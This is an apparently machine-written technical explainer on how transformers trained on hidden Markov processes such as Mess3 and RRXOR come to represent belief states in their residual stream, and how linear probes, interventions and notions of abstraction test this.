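# How a transformer's internal picture of a hidden process forms during training, and how to check it

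## A network that sees tokens and a process it never sees

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their tokens are words or fragments of words. During training on a large number of sequences, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) so that it puts more probability on the tokens that actually follow. The network receives only the tokens and has no direct access to the process that produced them, such as a person writing or a board game being played.

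Nobody can write down the process that produces English, so it is hard to say what a network trained on English should contain. With a small artificial process, a researcher can work out exactly what an ideal predictor of its output would have to keep track of, train a transformer on that output, and look for that quantity inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and found the quantity, laid out in the shape of a fractal.

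### The residual stream and training

At every token position a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts out as the embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token at that position, and the layers then act on it in turn. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) that follows it works on one position at a time. Each reads the stream through a linear map and adds its own result back in, so that

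final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

After the last layer another linear map, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score per possible token, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to give probabilities. (Most transformers also rescale the vector before each reading, a step called layer normalisation.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. It observes that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. It also observes that the individual coordinates have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason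 to expect any single coordinate to mean something, and it makes more sense to look for directions, planes and larger subspaces.

Training starts from random weights. At each step the network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of sequences. The loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The 2024 experiment used a network that is tiny by modern standards, with a 64-dimensional residual stream, four layers of one attention head each and a window of ten tokens. It was trained for a million steps on batches of 64 freshly generated sequences. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find when a feature of the finished network appeared.

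### A process with hidden states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a machine with a set of internal states. At each step it moves at random to a state, possibly the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens. One matrix T(x) for each token x is enough to specify the machine. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that a machine in state i moves to state j and emits x. Adding the matrices for all the tokens gives the ordinary transition matrix, whose rows each sum to one.

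The standard test case is Mess3, a family of HMMs with two parameters, x and α, which Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) defined in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. It has three latent states, here numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each has its own token, A, B and C respectively. At each step, the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability x, then emits the own token of the state it is now in with probability α. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains that a low x makes the machine more likely to stay in its current state, and a high α makes the tokens more informative about the state.

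The usual setting is x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075. For token A, this gives the following matrix.

| T(A) | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
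| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top left entry, 0.90 × 0.85, is the probability of staying in state 1 and emitting A. The entry below it, 0.05 × 0.85, is the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 and emitting A. Relabelling gives the matrices for B and C.

A machine with these settings stays in a state for ten ticks on average, so its output has long stretches of mostly one token, with the others appearing occasionally. A single B among many As might mean that the machine has moved to state 2, or it might be an unusual emission from state 1. The next few tokens will help show which.

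### The belief update

Suppose that an observer knows all three matrices and lacks only the present state. The best such an observer can do is to hold a probability for each state, η = (η₁, η₂, η₃). This is the belief state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

The multiplication moves the old belief forward through the possible transitions and weights each destination state by how likely it is to emit x. The result is the joint probability of x and each state. These probabilities no longer sum to one, so the update divides them by their sum, which is the probability the observer would have given to x before seeing it.

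Before any tokens arrive, the right belief is the stationary distribution, the share of time the machine spends in each state over the long run. In Mess3, this is one third for each state by symmetry. If the first token is A, the update uses the column sums of T(A), which are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Multiplying each by one third gives 0.2833, 0.025 and 0.025, which total one third. Dividing by that total gives a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

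The next token is B. The machine has moved again since the A, so before B is taken into account, the chance that it is in state 1 is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the chance for each of the other states is 0.11375. States 1, 2 and 3 emit B with probabilities 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. Multiplying each state's chance by its probability of emitting B gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, which total 0.1632. Dividing by that total gives a belief of about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), so state 2 is now somewhat more likely than state 1, which the earlier A had favored.

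The belief is enough to predict the next token. The probability of token x is the sum of the entries of η T(x), the same divisor as before. In Mess3, this simplifies to about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state whose own token is x.

| Tokens so far | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability of A, B, C next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
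| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| B, A | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens but lead to different beliefs, so the order of the tokens matters as well as their counts. In a long run of As, the belief in state 1 levels off at about 0.989 and never reaches certainty, because the machine could always have just changed state.

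The short rule can also be inverted. Subtracting 0.114 from the exact next-token probabilities and dividing by 0.659 gives the belief. The belief could therefore be recovered from the output probabilities of any transformer that predicted Mess3 perfectly, however it computed them. This makes Mess3 a convenient but somewhat lenient test case, since predicting well is nearly the same as having the belief. In other processes, a transformer can predict the next token well without having the belief.

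### Why predicting takes more than generating

Different beliefs about a hidden state can lead to the same next-token prediction. A simple example is a process that Shai, Marzen and colleagues call Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats. Consider an observer who starts with no idea where in the cycle the process is. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the coin flip comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. The chance that the next token is a 1 is one half in both cases, but the forecasts for the token after that differ. It is certainly a 0 in the first case, and it is a 1 with probability three quarters in the second.

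Two contexts can thus lead to the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs about the hidden process. An observer who ignored the difference would predict the next token just as well but do worse a step later. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network must keep all information relevant to the whole future to predict each next token as well as possible, because everything it knows about the past passes through a single running state. A transformer can look back at earlier positions and recompute what it needs, so the corresponding claim for transformers is a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

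A machine that generates Zero-One-Random needs three states and is always in one of them. An observer can hold seven different beliefs about which one: the initial belief, three other mixtures, and three certainties. Every sufficiently long sequence leads to one of the three certainties. The beliefs and the tokens that lead from one to another form another HMM, called the mixed-state presentation. This idea is part of computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the physics of chaotic systems. In Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers compares the observer to someone waking up in the morning, who may know how the world works in general but still needs to take in data to find out what state it is in.

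A transformer therefore has to do two kinds of inference on different timescales. During training, its weights have to come to reflect the matrices of the process. Then, within each new sequence, the weights stay fixed and the activations have to reflect a belief about the process's current state, which changes with every token.

Many different HMMs can generate exactly the same sequences, so the data alone cannot show which set of hidden states is the real one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on prediction. It uses generalised HMMs, which can represent any probability distribution over token sequences, and defines a predictive vector that an observer updates by the same multiply-and-renormalise rule. Two contexts with the same predictive vector give the same probabilities for all future tokens. For an ordinary HMM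 such as Mess3, the predictive vector is the belief state.

### The triangle and the fractal

A belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Because they sum to one, only two can vary independently, so every possible belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, called a simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. If the triangle has a height of one, the probability of a state equals the point's distance from the side opposite that state's corner. Belief geometry is the pattern formed by the points for all the beliefs that sequences of tokens can lead to.

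For Zero-One-Random the pattern is seven dots. For Mess3 it is infinite because of how each token updates the belief. Each token acts as a map that takes the triangle into itself. The map for A sends the triangle to a smaller one, with one corner very near certainty about state 1, at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), and the others at about (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). The maps for B and C do the same toward the other two corners. So after one token the belief must lie in one of three smaller triangles, which overlap slightly. After two tokens it lies in one of nine smaller triangles inside those, after three in one of 27, and so on. The set of beliefs that remains in the long run consists of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself, which is the defining property of many familiar fractals.

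Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, give the general theory. A set of shrinking maps like these, with one chosen at random at each step, is an iterated function system, and the reachable beliefs are its attractor. They measure the distance between two beliefs by the largest disagreement in log-odds over any pair of states. A matrix with only positive entries always reduces this distance, and a formula of Garrett Birkhoff's gives the rate. For Mess3 the rate is 17/19, so each token cuts the distance to at most about 89 per cent of its previous value. Two observers who start with different beliefs and see the same tokens will therefore converge.

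Zero-One-Random has only a handful of beliefs because its present state and the emitted token together fix the next state, a property called unifilarity. Mess3 lacks this property, since any state can lead to any other on any token. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that, as with Mess3, the set of beliefs for machines without the property is typically infinite and often a fractal, even if the machine itself has only two or three states. Some of these fractals are nearly solid. For noisier versions of Mess3, with α = 0.6, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated fractal dimensions of about 1.8 and 1.9, where a line has dimension 1 and a filled triangle has dimension 2.

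The latest token determines which of the three large triangles the belief is in, the token before it determines which smaller triangle within that one, and older tokens determine finer and finer detail. Someone looking for this pattern inside a network could therefore find three blurry clumps in the right places even if the network used only the last token. The finer detail is hard to get without combining many tokens in the right way.

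### Probes, divergences and interventions

To look for the belief in a network, researchers run it on many contexts, record the residual stream vector a for each, and compute the true belief b for the same contexts. With the network's weights frozen, they fit a linear probe b̂ = Wa + c, choosing the matrix W and the offset c to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared distance between b̂ and b. Since this error depends on how much the target varies, many studies instead report R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. R² is 1 when the probe reconstructs the belief perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant guess at the average belief, which for Mess3 is the centre of the triangle. The probe is linear because the network's own layers read the stream linearly, so they could also read whatever the probe finds, whereas a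 more powerful decoder might work out the belief for itself from a plain record of the tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a prediction q differs from a true distribution p. It is the sum over tokens of p log(p/q), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a predictor of Mess3 uses only the last token. After A and then B, it would give probabilities of (0.163, 0.674, 0.163), while the correct ones are (0.348, 0.504, 0.148). The divergence, about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is exactly the extra loss that the predictor has on average in that context from not using the A. The same idea can be used to measure a network's progress in training. No predictor can bring the loss to zero on a random process, so *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) subtracts the loss of the ideal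 Bayesian observer from the network's loss on the same sequences. The difference, called the excess loss, equals in expectation the average KL divergence between the ideal predictions and the network's.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. An intervention tests for this directly by overwriting part of an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as it should. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, make this test precise for Mess3, where the right answer can be computed. They choose a change in the belief, use the probe to calculate a change in the residual stream that would produce it, add that change to the activation and let the network finish. Suppose the context is a single A and the edit moves the probe's reading from (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.075, 0.85, 0.075). If the network relies on what the probe reads,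 its next-token probabilities should change from (0.674, 0.163, 0.163) to (0.163, 0.674, 0.163). The intervention loss is the average squared gap between the output after the edit and the output that the new belief implies. If the output did not change at all in this example, the squared gap would be about 0.52.

With these tools, one can ask three questions about a transformer trained on a hidden process. The first is whether its residual stream represents the full belief, a coarser grouping of the latent states, or separate beliefs about separate parts of the process. The second is how that representation changes from the random initial weights to the last checkpoint. The third is whether the probe has found a real representation or would have scored just as well on any network that retained a few recent tokens.

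## Reading the belief state with a linear map

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer's residual stream carries the belief state by comparing the network's activations on every possible input with the beliefs an ideal observer would hold after the same inputs. If a linear map turns the activations into those beliefs, the residual stream carries the belief state. Later studies have mostly kept this procedure and varied the details. For Mess3, the procedure is as follows.

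1. Run the trained network on every sequence that fits in its window. With three tokens and ten positions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full sequences. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so these sequences contain 88,572 distinct contexts of one to ten tokens.
2. For each context, record the residual stream vector a at a chosen layer. Here it has 64 numbers.
3. Compute the exact belief b for each context by starting from the stationary distribution and applying the belief update once per token.
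4. Fit the map b ≈ Wa + c by least squares. W and c together have 195 entries.
5. Apply the map to every activation and plot the results in the triangle. Colour each point by the true belief for its context, with the three probabilities as amounts of red, green and blue.

The three probabilities sum to one, so the fitted map depends on only two directions in the 64-dimensional residual stream. The colours matter as much as the shape because they show whether the map sends each activation to the belief for its own context.

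Shai and colleagues applied this method to the last layer of their Mess3 network at the end of training. The projected activations formed the predicted fractal, somewhat blurred, with the colours in the right places. The mean squared error was 0.0004. Its square root, 0.02, is roughly how far a projected point lies from the true belief, in a triangle with sides 1.41 long. For comparison, a probe that always output the centre of the triangle would have a mean squared error of 0.40 after a single token.

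For the error to be this small, the residual stream must carry information about at least the last three tokens, combined in roughly the right way. For example, an observer who has seen A, A, B holds the belief (0.540, 0.423, 0.037), while one who has seen B, A, B holds (0.119, 0.860, 0.020), which is 0.6 away. For other sequences, the probe is too imprecise to show much history. After three As in a row, changing the token before them from A to B moves the belief by less than 0.01.

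### What the checks rule out

Shai and colleagues checked whether a regression from 64 dimensions could produce a fractal from any large cloud of points. They shuffled the true beliefs among the contexts, which left the target's fractal shape unchanged, and fitted the map again, repeating this 1,000 times. The new maps sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle.

That settles the suspicion, although the outcome was nearly certain in advance. With 64 inputs and 88,572 unrelated targets, a regression would be expected to explain less than 0.1 per cent of the variance by chance. The shuffle is also a weak test of anything subtler, because it cuts every link between context and belief at once. A network that encoded only the last token would do far better on the real beliefs than on the shuffled ones. Across the nine two-token contexts, counted equally, the last token alone accounts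 for 74 per cent of the variance in the belief.

They also fitted the map on a random 20 per cent of the contexts and tested it on the other 80 per cent, again 1,000 times. The error stayed about the same, so the map is not memorising individual contexts. However, the held-out contexts are new only to the probe. The network trained on 64 million sequences, an average of more than a thousand for each possible sequence, though rare ones came up far less often. Most held-out contexts also end in the same several tokens as some of the fitted ones, and so have nearly the same belief. A probe that relied on a few recent tokens would therefore pass this test too.

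Shai and colleagues also repeated the regression at a few earlier training checkpoints. The fractal sharpened gradually, and the probe's error fell along with the prediction loss, so the fine detail comes from training rather than from the architecture or the random initial weights. Some link between loss and probe error is expected on Mess3 anyway, because exact next-token predictions determine the belief. The early checkpoints don't show how much of the coarse shape an untrained network would give, and measuring that needs a separate control. Farrugia-Roberts has since followed longer training runs.

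### When beliefs and predictions come apart

Mess3's next-token probabilities are a rescaled copy of the belief, so the distance between any two predictions is 0.659 times the distance between the corresponding beliefs. A reader made essentially this point under the forum post in which Shai and colleagues first described the result, noting that a probe that shows the geometry of beliefs shows the geometry of next-token predictions equally well. Because training directly rewards good next-token predictions, the Mess3 fractal is no evidence that the network keeps any information beyond them, even when the result passes all of these checks.

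For that, Shai and colleagues use a second process, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR). It emits two fair coin flips, then their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if the flips agree and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. It has five hidden states. In one, the process is about to make the first flip. In two others, the first flip has come up 0 or 1. In the last two, the process is about to emit an XOR of 0 or 1. No two tokens in the output are correlated, so the pattern appears only in groups of three or more, and counting pairs does not help predict it.

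Suppose an observer knows where the process is in its cycle and has just seen the first flip. The next token is another fair flip, whatever the first one was. But if the first flip was 0, the next two tokens will be 00 or 11, and if it was 1, they will be 01 or 10. The observer's beliefs in these two cases give the same prediction for the next token, but an observer who merged them could not predict the token after that.

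This happens throughout the process. The probability that the next token is 0 is

½ + ½(b₀ − b₁)

where b₀ and b₁ are the beliefs that the process is about to emit an XOR of 0 or of 1. That is a single number, whereas a belief over five states has four free coordinates. Applying the update again and again from the starting belief produces 36 different beliefs and then no new ones. These 36 share only 11 next-token predictions, and ten of them predict a fair flip.

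| | Mess3 | RRXOR |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3 | 5 |
| Tokens | 3 | 2 |
| Free coordinates in a belief | 2 | 4 |
| Free coordinates in a next-token prediction | 2 | 1 |
| Reachable beliefs | infinitely many | 36 |
| Beliefs that share a next-token prediction | none | most |
| Where the regression finds the beliefs | single layers, including the last | only all layers together |

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on RRXOR and ran the regression on its last layer, but the belief geometry did not appear there or in any other single layer. They then joined the vectors from all the layers end to end and fitted one map from the combined vector. The mapped activations clustered around the 36 beliefs in the right arrangement.

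To check that next-token predictions could not explain the result, they measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the probe's output, then compared it with the distance between the true beliefs and the distance between the next-token predictions. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for the probe's distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the predictions. In Mess3, both necessarily matched well.

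The successful fit is evidence that the network kept more than its next-token prediction. If it had kept only that prediction, the ten beliefs that predict a fair flip would all have landed on one point, and no map could have separated them. The contrast between 0.95 and 0.31 is weaker evidence, because Shai and colleagues had fitted the probe to the beliefs. Any successful fit would give a high first number, and the process itself would then largely determine the second.

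The fit also had much more freedom here than in Mess3. Four layers of width 64 supply at least 256 numbers per context, and RRXOR can produce only 1,046 different contexts of up to ten tokens. A regression with those dimensions would reach an R² of about 0.25 on random targets. That is far too weak a fit to produce a clean separation into 36 clusters, but the paper's shuffling and cross-validation checks are for Mess3. Both would be worth running on RRXOR too.

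Shai explains in Filan's interview why the last layer can do without these distinctions. Only the unembedding follows it, and that only computes scores for the next token. Since no attention layer follows, information in the last layer at one position cannot reach later positions. A distinction that will matter only later is useful in the earlier layers, where later positions can still read it. This explains why the network can lose the distinctions without predicting worse, but not why it does lose them. Riechers says that, as far as he knows, they could persist, and that he would like to understand this better. Filan asks whether the last layer might handle the next token, the layer before it the token after that, and so on. Riechers doubts that the layers divide the work so neatly, because a network with N layers could then model only processes with a memory of N tokens.

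The forum post by Shai and colleagues had left out RRXOR. About 600 days later, Shai reviewed the post and regretted the omission, because RRXOR tests more directly for information beyond the next token. He added that a team was working on more precise tests of the difference.

### From decodable to represented

A low probe error shows that the belief is linearly decodable from the activations. Concluding that the network represents the belief requires several more premises, some much safer than others.

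It is hard to dispute that a network with nearly the lowest possible loss must distinguish contexts that call for different next-token predictions. The claim that it must also distinguish contexts that differ only in their more distant futures goes further. The theorem about recurrent networks does not cover transformers, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that a transformer makes these further distinctions across all the layers at a position taken together. Their main support is the RRXOR result.

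A network that keeps all the relevant information might not represent it as probabilities over hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state broadly, as any function of the history that is as useful for predicting the future as the history itself. A word-for-word copy of all the tokens meets this definition. Singling out probabilities over hidden states therefore requires a further criterion, and the data alone do not determine which hidden states those are.

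Shai and colleagues answer that every process has a standard description in terms of the probabilities of all possible futures, and that this corresponds to a minimal machine. The reason is in the algebra. From a belief η, the probability that the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ come next is the sum of the entries of

η T(w₁) T(w₂) … T(wₙ)

This is linear in η. In a minimal machine, no two beliefs give the same probabilities for every future, so the belief differs from the full list of future probabilities only by a linear change of coordinates. A linear probe works equally well in any such coordinates, so its success doesn't depend on which of the equivalent minimal machines we choose.

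None of this implies that the network will store the belief linearly. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for why it should. Shai and colleagues cite a counterexample by Rick Goldstein, who chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts RRXOR perfectly but its belief geometry is not linear. The linear arrangement in trained networks is therefore an empirical discovery about what gradient descent tends to find.

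The next premise is that the network computed the belief state, rather than the probe. Researchers use linear probes for this reason, but a linear probe doesn't guarantee it. A vector of 64 numbers can hold many functions of the recent tokens, and a weighted sum of enough of them might approximate the belief state even if the network had never computed it. How close the approximation would be has to be measured, and comparing the trained network with its own shuffled targets does not measure this.

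Calling something a representation usually implies that the network uses it. The regression cannot show this because it only analyzes the activations and does not change them in the running network. A forum reader asked whether editing the belief in the residual stream would make the transformer's predictions match the new belief, and Shai replied that they had not tried it. Emneby and colleagues have since tried it on the same network, with poor results for the directions found by ordinary least squares. Shai and colleagues also say they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

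### Is the fractal just what Bayesian tracking looks like?

The forum post by Shai and colleagues drew the objection that its striking picture made the result look more impressive than it was. The fractal comes from the belief updates, so anything that tracks the hidden state using Bayes' rule will produce the same fractal. One reader called it largely an artefact of how the data was displayed, and suspected that some step between the activations and the plot was producing it.

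Shai replied that the team had chosen Mess3 because its beliefs form a fractal, which made the prediction hard to satisfy by accident. He said that a linear projection of the residual stream gives the picture with no further processing. The reader, who had said that this would be enough to change their mind, withdrew the objection.

Another reader thought the finding should have surprised nobody. This reader argued that a system that predicts an HMM well has to keep a probability for each hidden state, and cited the good regulator theorem, a result from control theory which holds, roughly, that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Shai answered that the belief geometry differs from both the next-token probabilities, which the model is trained directly to predict, and the structure of the machine that generates the data, which is what people usually mean by a world model.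 A supporter of the work came closer to the objector's position, writing that, for someone who understands the theory, "it can't be any other way". Both of them thought the linearity was the new part.

The objection about the fractal is correct. The fractal follows once the residual stream represents the three probabilities linearly, so it is not a second piece of evidence. It is still useful because a crude approximation to the belief would visibly get the detail wrong. Shai's reply about next-token probabilities is right for RRXOR but not for Mess3, where the two geometries coincide, and the only trained network the post showed was trained on Mess3. The supporter's claim seems too strong. The theory describes optimal predictors, which trained networks only approach, and Goldstein's construction shows that even an optimal predictor need not represent the belief linearly.

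### Layer, position and target

Two researchers can run this procedure on the same network and get different answers, depending on what they decide to record and to predict.

The most obvious choice is which layer to read. In Mess3, the error at the last layer is almost the same before the final layer normalisation (0.0004) as after it (0.0003). The geometry changes more from layer to layer, and Shai describes to Filan how it builds up. The embedding gives three points, one for each token. The first attention layer adds a filled triangle to each point, making three triangles arranged in a triangle. The MLP then stretches these towards the belief geometry, and later layers add finer structure.

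Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, reports that the activations between the first attention layer and its MLP form their own pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this pattern from the limits on what attention can compute. A regression onto the full beliefs at that stage could give a middling score without revealing the pattern. Simplex made it visible with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and needs no target.

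The target belief should be based on the same tokens that the network has received. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), each sequence begins with a special start token, and at position t the network has received only the tokens before x_t and has to predict x_t. The right target there is the belief given those earlier tokens. The belief after x_t would include a token that the network has not yet received, so using it as the target would make the network look worse than it is. The hidden state may also move between tokens, so the target could be the belief about either the current state or the next one. In Mess3, this choice does not affect R², provided that both beliefs use the same tokens, because moving one step ahead turns each probability b into 0.05 + 0.85b, which only shifts and rescales it.

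The fit also depends on how much weight each context gets. The regression formula in Shai and colleagues' paper counts every input equally, however rare it is. A run of ten As makes up about 2.6 per cent of the ten-token sequences that Mess3 produces, but the formula counts it as just one of 59,049 possible sequences. Emneby and colleagues instead weight each sequence by its probability. This measures how well the map holds on the data the network was trained to predict, whereas equal weighting measures how well it holds across all possible contexts, including ones that almost never occur.

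The target is the choice that is easiest to misread. Someone who does not know the exact beliefs might regress on the actual latent state, written as a vector s with a 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. For any linear map, the expected error then splits into two parts:

E‖s − (Wa + c)‖² = E‖s − b‖² + E‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

The cross term vanishes because b is the average of s over all the ways the process could have produced the context. The first part does not depend on the map, so with enough data sampled from the process, both regressions give the same W and c. Their scores differ because the tokens leave the latent state uncertain, so a probe can recover the belief perfectly and still score low against the state. After one token of Mess3, such a probe would have an R² of 0.60 against the state.

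Scoring the probe only by how often it identifies the right state can lead to the opposite mistake. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the regression to a language model trained on text steered by a hidden eight-state process. A control model there had a low R² on the belief but still identified the current state more often than chance. After enough tokens from one state, the ideal belief is close to certainty, and a model can then identify the state without having learned how the states follow one another.

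The next-token distribution would be a poor target for RRXOR, since a probe could succeed on it and miss three of the belief's four dimensions. For Mess3 it is equivalent to the belief, but the softmax requires the last layer to supply log-probabilities, which are not a linear function of the belief. Over the nine two-token contexts, the best linear map from the exact log-probabilities to the beliefs leaves a mean squared error of about 0.005. Shai and colleagues found an error of 0.0003 over all contexts after the final normalisation. The last layer thus allows a more accurate linear reading of the belief than the output scores alone would give, though this does not mean that the network uses the extra accuracy.

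A researcher who regresses on beliefs also has to choose which machine defines them. For some processes, an ordinary HMM would need infinitely many states, while a more general machine, whose states need not behave like ordinary probabilities, needs only a few. Simplex reports that networks trained on such processes represent the beliefs of the more general machine, not those of the HMM. A probe for the HMM's beliefs could therefore fail even on a network that had learned the process well.

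## What counts as an abstraction of the hidden process

The choice of machine can also mislead in the other direction. If the machine behind the target has more states than are needed to predict the tokens, a probe can recover a belief about all of them from a network that has learned something simpler. Saying that such a network has learned an abstraction of the process is ambiguous, because researchers use the word in several ways. Some mean a grouping of histories, and some mean a grouping of latent states. Others also require the grouped states to predict their own future, or require interventions on the network to have matching effects. A process with four latent states is enough to show how these definitions differ.

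### Four probabilities from one number

States 1 and 2 form block one, and states 3 and 4 form block two. As in Mess3, the machine moves first and then emits a token from its new state.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Chance that this state emits A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| state 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| state 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
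| state 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The only other token is B. From every state, the machine stays in the same block with probability 0.9 and changes block with probability 0.1.

An observer who starts with equal belief in all four states gives each block a probability of 0.5. After seeing an A, the observer weighs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for block one against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for block two, so the probability of block one rises to 0.80. The machine then moves, and that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After a second A, the weights are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, and the probability of block one rises to about 0.92.

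Within a block the belief never favours either state. States 1 and 2 start out equal, receive the same share of probability from block two, exchange probability symmetrically with each other, and emit A equally often. So if p is the belief in block one, the full belief is always

(p/2, p/2, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2)

| Tokens so far | Belief in block one | Belief in states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of A next |
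|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.644 |
| A, A | 0.919 | 0.460, 0.460, 0.040, 0.040 | 0.701 |
| A, B | 0.416 | 0.208, 0.208, 0.292, 0.292 | 0.460 |

The last column equals 0.26 + 0.48p, so a network needs only p to predict perfectly. Suppose its residual stream encodes only p, along a single direction. A linear probe for the four-state belief will still reach an R² of 1, because each of the four probabilities is a linear function of p. The probe's own matrix and offset supply the even split. Someone who saw only the R² might conclude that the network had learned four hidden states. Testing on held-out contexts would not reveal the mistake, because the formula holds in every context, and neither would shuffling the targets.

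### Causal states group histories

Computational mechanics groups histories into causal states without referring to latent states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after either one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes the causal states as the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all of their predictive power. Any coarser grouping would merge histories with different forecasts. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the ε-machine of the process. The current causal state and the next token always determine the next causal state, even if the latent state remains uncertain.

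In the four-state process, two histories have the same future exactly when they lead to the same p, so there is one causal state for each value p can take. Each further A in an unbroken run raises p a little, towards a limit of about 0.96, so p can take infinitely many values. Even the coarsest abstraction of this process therefore has infinitely many states, all on a line, although the process has only four latent states and two blocks.

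### Lumping groups latent states

Lumping a Markov chain means merging some of its states into macro-states and tracking only those. Rosas and colleagues call a chain strongly lumpable if the sequence of macro-states is itself a Markov chain whatever distribution the original chain starts from, and its transition probabilities don't depend on that distribution. To check this, one sums each row of the transition matrix over each block, where a block is the set of states merged into one macro-state. All the states in a block must have the same total probability of moving into each block. Here states 1 and 2 both have probability 0.9 of moving into block one and 0.1 of moving into block two, and states 3 and 4 have the reverse, so the four-state chain lumps into a two-state chain.

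For an HMM, the same condition has to hold for each token's matrix T(x) separately. Otherwise the tokens would carry information about the machine's state within the block, and an observer might need that information to update the block belief. The four-state process meets this condition too, so a two-state HMM generates exactly the same sequences of tokens.

Merging the wrong states can make a process harder to follow. Rosas and colleagues give a three-state example, described here with numbers added for illustration. States a and b both move to a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while c moves to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. Someone who sees the states needs to remember only whether the last one was c, since a and b have the same future. If b and c are merged, an observer sees only "a" or "not a". The chance that a comes next is then 0.25 after an a followed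 by one "not a", 0.16 after two and 0.12 after three. It keeps falling because a longer run makes c more likely, so the merged process has infinitely many causal states instead of the original two.

### When the macro-level predicts itself

Closure is the requirement that a macro-level should forecast its own future as well as full knowledge of the detail would. Let X be the sequence of latent states and Z the sequence of blocks. Rosas and colleagues call Z informationally closed if

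I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

The left side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the detailed past adds to a forecast of the blocks once the past blocks are known. In the four-state process it adds nothing. For example, the chance of staying in block one is 0.9 whether we know that the machine is in state 1 or only that it is in block one.

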